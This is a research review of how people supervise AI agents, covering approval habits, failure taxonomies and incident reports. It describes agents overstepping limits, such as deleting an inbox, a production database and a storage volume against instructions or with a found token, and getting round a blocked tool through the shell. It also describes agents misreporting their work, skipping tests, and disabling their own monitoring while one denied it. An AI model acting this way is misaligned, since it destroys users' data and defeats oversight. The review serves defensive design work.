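Developers who inspected *diffs*, which list the exact changes to each file, were an exception. They were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or people who read diffs may also tend to read approval prompts.

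Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the gap. But the result gives designers little reason to expect that warning users about incidents will be enough. Skitka's students also kept following wrong instructions after training.

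The 61% measures habits, not how many harmful actions got through, and the survey had no question about which actions people had already allowed through standing rules.

### Failures as users see them

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them focused on coding or running language models, to find out what users object to. They looked for cases where an agent did a task in a way the user hadn't expected, and excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, the model was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. The researchers defined 23 categories in seven groups, which the table describes in plainer terms.

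| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Says it updated a file that it left unchanged |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Makes a change that is hard to reverse without asking |
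| Poor social behavior | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | Skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

The shares show what people post about, which may differ from what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also gave each of 73 experienced users short descriptions of five failures and asked whether they had encountered them. The ranking from their answers was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit.

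Participants thought the more serious failures would be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). They rated bypassing a security control and exposing information as the two most serious. Only 5 of the 17 people asked about bypassed security controls had experienced one, and only 1 of the 14 asked about exposed information had experienced it. These failures may be rare, or people may have missed them. People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than those who had only imagined it, but that would be true even if most such failures went unnoticed, because people can report only the failures they notice.

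The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies from people who had experienced the failure). For failures of authority, people more often proposed changing permissions, which is the stronger remedy if the harness enforces them.

Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* also stepped in more often to correct a misunderstanding than to prevent damage. When asked why they stepped in, 65% selected a misunderstood task, 51% selected changes beyond the request, and 34% selected a risky or destructive command. A prompt that only lets developers allow or block a command does little to correct a misunderstanding.

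### Regret over an email

Users can also be unhappy with an action they requested, even when it goes reasonably well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and the command line. In one task, the students had the agent write and send an email to a professor. The agent sent it without showing a draft, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One student acknowledged asking for the email to be sent but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it.

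Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without further approval. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Finding the right version of an assignment to hand in scored lowest, although the researchers considered it the highest-stakes task. The agent only identified the file, so the student could still check it before submitting it.

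This supports asking before a message leaves the user's control, but there are other possible reasons for the email's low ratings. Students rated it the least successful task (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so its quality may have contributed. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the ratings. Even if students want a confirmation after an unpleasant surprise, they may stop reading confirmations after seeing many of them.

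What the students wanted depended strongly on the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Both results can be true, because a broad activity like testing can include both harmless and irreversible actions. They suggest that permissions should depend more on the particular action than on the kind of project.

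### The work of supervising

Supervising agents takes time that people hoped to save by delegating. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard that each correction creates another round of review, since the agent may have changed something else. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code just to make a small change, such as adjusting a font size.

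Records can be just as hard to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with an agent. Yet in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, while 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A log may still be useful after something has gone wrong, when the user knows what to search for.

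Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it fails, *observation* of its actions, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when something goes wrong. In the systems they observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, but being able to pause an agent helps little if people can't tell when to do it.

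More control also means more work for the user. The biologists debated how much of the scientific method to put in their requests. In one small test, an agent did slightly better with a detailed request than with a sparse one, but the detailed request cost more to run. It also required the scientists to do much of the thinking in advance, which made the agent's success less impressive.

The recommendations in *The Oversight Fallacy* divide this work between the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. Builders should:

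- let users click part of a result to see the steps behind it
- provide practical controls and explain what they do
- choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise.

Organizations should:

- secure access to logs and independent review after an incident
- give the people responsible for oversight enough time, training and authority to stop an agent
- set up reviews by teams and the organization, so that oversight doesn't depend on one user.

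Passi and Singh warn that without such support, users may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The laboratory cases make the need for these measures plausible, but they don't test whether the measures work. The biologists were evaluating agents on tasks with known answers, so they had more reason and opportunity to find mistakes than most users do. Passi also coauthored the interview study with developers, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

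### What people say and what they do

Some of these accounts match measured behavior. A third of respondents to the permission survey said they had become less careful over time, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Developers say they put a lot of effort into plans, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands.

People's reports of their own care are harder to reconcile with the experiments. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully and recognized the danger, they would have caught at least that share of the planted commands, but they caught 13.6%. Part of the gap may be because the testers had nothing at stake or did not understand the commands. The survey answers also vary with the question. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention to permissions more generally, 70.1% said they paid close attention.

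People may also relax firm limits when they see a request. In the survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. In Yan's experiment, however, participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out, although developers might keep to their limits better with real data.

Open interview questions can also miss common problems that people don't recall unprompted. Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, before showing them any descriptions of failures. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and together they named 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive praise or apology, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it.

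In the preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the researchers told 12 people that users sometimes do little to check an AI assistant's work, then asked whether this matched their own experience. Prompting people this way helps them remember and makes it easier to admit to not checking, but it can also suggest an answer and make it easier to agree without a particular occasion in mind.

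People can be wrong even about work they have just done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19% longer with them. The researchers could detect this error because they had also timed the programmers. Surveys of permission habits would be more informative if paired with logs of what each respondent approved and how long they looked at it.

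## Incident reports

Zhong and colleagues, who built the filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review, also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them come from GitHub, where developers post software problems. Of the 290 reports, 158 involve confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone.

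We can't tell from these reports how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how many bad commands users blocked but didn't report. The reports are useful for their detail, which often includes the user's instruction, the command that ran and what happened afterward.

### How user review failed

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user's settings approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. (Six reports must involve both.)

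One of the opaque prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so the user can't judge it without opening the file. Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a script with its own error checks and a search. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would have let the agent edit any file in the same way.

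Some prompts had simpler faults. Users complained about a dialog that scrolled past the agent's reasoning, a notification that left out the command, and a keyboard shortcut that approved a prompt and also sent the user's half-typed message. Experiments with carefully prepared prompts are unlikely to reveal problems like these. The reports also show inattention, as when one user approved the deletion of configuration files several times without reading the prompts.

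The 80 reports are a poor basis for estimating the risk of turning prompts off. They make up 28% of the collection, close to the share of interactive Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off, but this doesn't show that automatic approval adds little risk. The reports cover 13 products, and many describe weaknesses rather than damage. People may also be less willing to publish a loss when they had switched off the protection themselves.

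The table shows the main causes. A report can have several.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard in the harness failed | 147 | The harness blocked its own file-reading tool, and the agent read the file with a shell command |
| The agent chose a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files the user had asked it to archive |
| Fixed permissions didn't suit the task | 130 | The harness allowed all edits in a project, and the agent discarded unsaved work |
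| The user's settings approved the action | 80 | The user had turned on YOLO mode |
| The agent didn't follow an instruction | 56 | It deleted three days of work with a command the project's rules prohibited |
| The prompt didn't show the effect | 31 | The script hidden behind `python3 setup.py` |
| The agent followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | A web page led it to leak passwords |

Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. The 40% figure is probably too high for ordinary accidents, because someone who restores a file in a minute is less likely to report it.

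### An inbox and an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The same workflow had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

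Yue's real inbox was much larger. By her account, its size triggered compaction, which condenses a long session, and this removed her instruction. The agent then began moving old messages to the trash. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept going, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her as telling the agent afterward that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes."

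Yue expected to approve every change, but nothing outside the model enforced this. The task only required suggestions, so the agent could have done it with permission to read mail but not delete it. She also had no working stop control on her phone. Her messages were just more text for the model, whereas ending the processes shut down the program that carried out its commands. It is unclear whether the model read her messages and continued, or whether the messages were queued until it finished its current work.

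Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had tested the agent more thoroughly than many users would. Her test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success showed only that the agent followed the instruction while the instruction was still in its context. A trial with a copy of the full inbox might have exposed the problem.

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The commands in Yue's screenshot were a little narrower, targeting messages from before February 15 that weren't on a list to keep. They moved mail to the trash, where a user can often recover it, but neither Goldman nor Willison reports whether Yue did.

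### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze and expected no changes without his permission, but the agent deleted his live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

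The freeze existed only as an instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's conclusion that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. He added that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this. The agent could also reach the live database during development work, so a mistake there could destroy real data. A stop button probably wouldn't have helped, because one of Lemkin's posts suggests he discovered the loss when he returned to the project.

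The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data using Replit's rollback. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Users should therefore be able to see an undo control and what it covers without having to ask the agent that caused the damage.

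Lemkin's agent admitted the deletion. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted, the agent continued as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing steps for recovering the files.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Separating the databases addresses this failure most directly, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

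### A deletion with no confirmation

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes a similar loss in April 2026 at the company, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

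The agent deleted the volume using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

Crane emphasizes that the agent afterward listed the safety rules it had broken. The agent wrote that list after the event, so it may not describe what caused the deletion. The rule it quoted about destructive commands referred specifically to Git commands, and the agent had sent its request to Railway. Deleting a database clearly violated the rule's purpose, but not its wording. A token that could change only web addresses would have blocked the deletion however the agent interpreted the rule.

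Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but a deletion through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

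Recovering the data took about three days. Meanwhile, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent a day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Some losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

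### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

An agent can also treat an ordinary instruction as permission for something the user never meant to allow. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. The agents were doing routine coding work, and their users presumably expected OpenAI's safety monitoring to stay in place. Both agents considered whether to preserve it, then took their instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely told its user that it had not removed a monitor.

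The agents were able to change the system that was supposed to monitor them. OpenAI said their behavior could be a "benign" form of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. It says it is making such changes harder. ABC News doesn't report any further damage or say when the monitoring was working again.

Two cases are little evidence of how often this happens. They are worrying because weakened monitoring makes later misbehavior harder to detect, which also means that a count of known cases could be too low.

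### Instructions and enforced boundaries

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* concludes from Yue's experience that a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. This cautious wording is justified, because Yue's instruction worked for weeks and users whose agents respect a limit seldom post about it. The incidents show that an instruction shouldn't be the only protection against serious damage, but not that instructions are useless.

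Better models will solve only part of the problem. Of the 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow an instruction, 38 involved an instruction it ignored and 28 involved one that had dropped out of its context; some involved both. A model that follows instructions more reliably should ignore fewer of them, but it still can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

Enforced rules can also leave gaps. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with a built-in tool could still delete it through the shell. A rule has to cover every way of accessing a file to protect it. Filters that search commands for forbidden words have a similar weakness, because many commands can delete the same file.

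Users may not be able to tell whether the harness blocks changes or the model has only been instructed not to make them, because a button labeled "Plan only" looks the same in both cases. One person reported that Claude Code's plan mode, which was supposed to prevent changes, relied only on instructions to the model and still allowed edits and shell commands. An interface could list the actions that the harness blocks.

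Strict limits also carry risk, because people remove them when they get in the way. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Permission to delete only the listed duplicates, expiring when the cleanup was done, would have protected the other files.

### Stopping an agent in time

A stop control helps only if the user can notice the problem and use the control before the harm is done. Yue noticed within minutes, but her messages had no effect. At PocketOS, one request deleted everything, so a stop button would have been useless once Railway accepted the request.

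Even when an agent deletes files one at a time, a person may be too slow to prevent the damage. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that average rate of about 466 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to notice and press Stop would already have lost nearly 4,700.

Designers can give people more time to respond by slowing the harm. A harness could pause after an unusual number of deletions, or it could stage deletions, as Zhong and colleagues' filesystem does. A service could keep deleted data for a period, as Railway now does.
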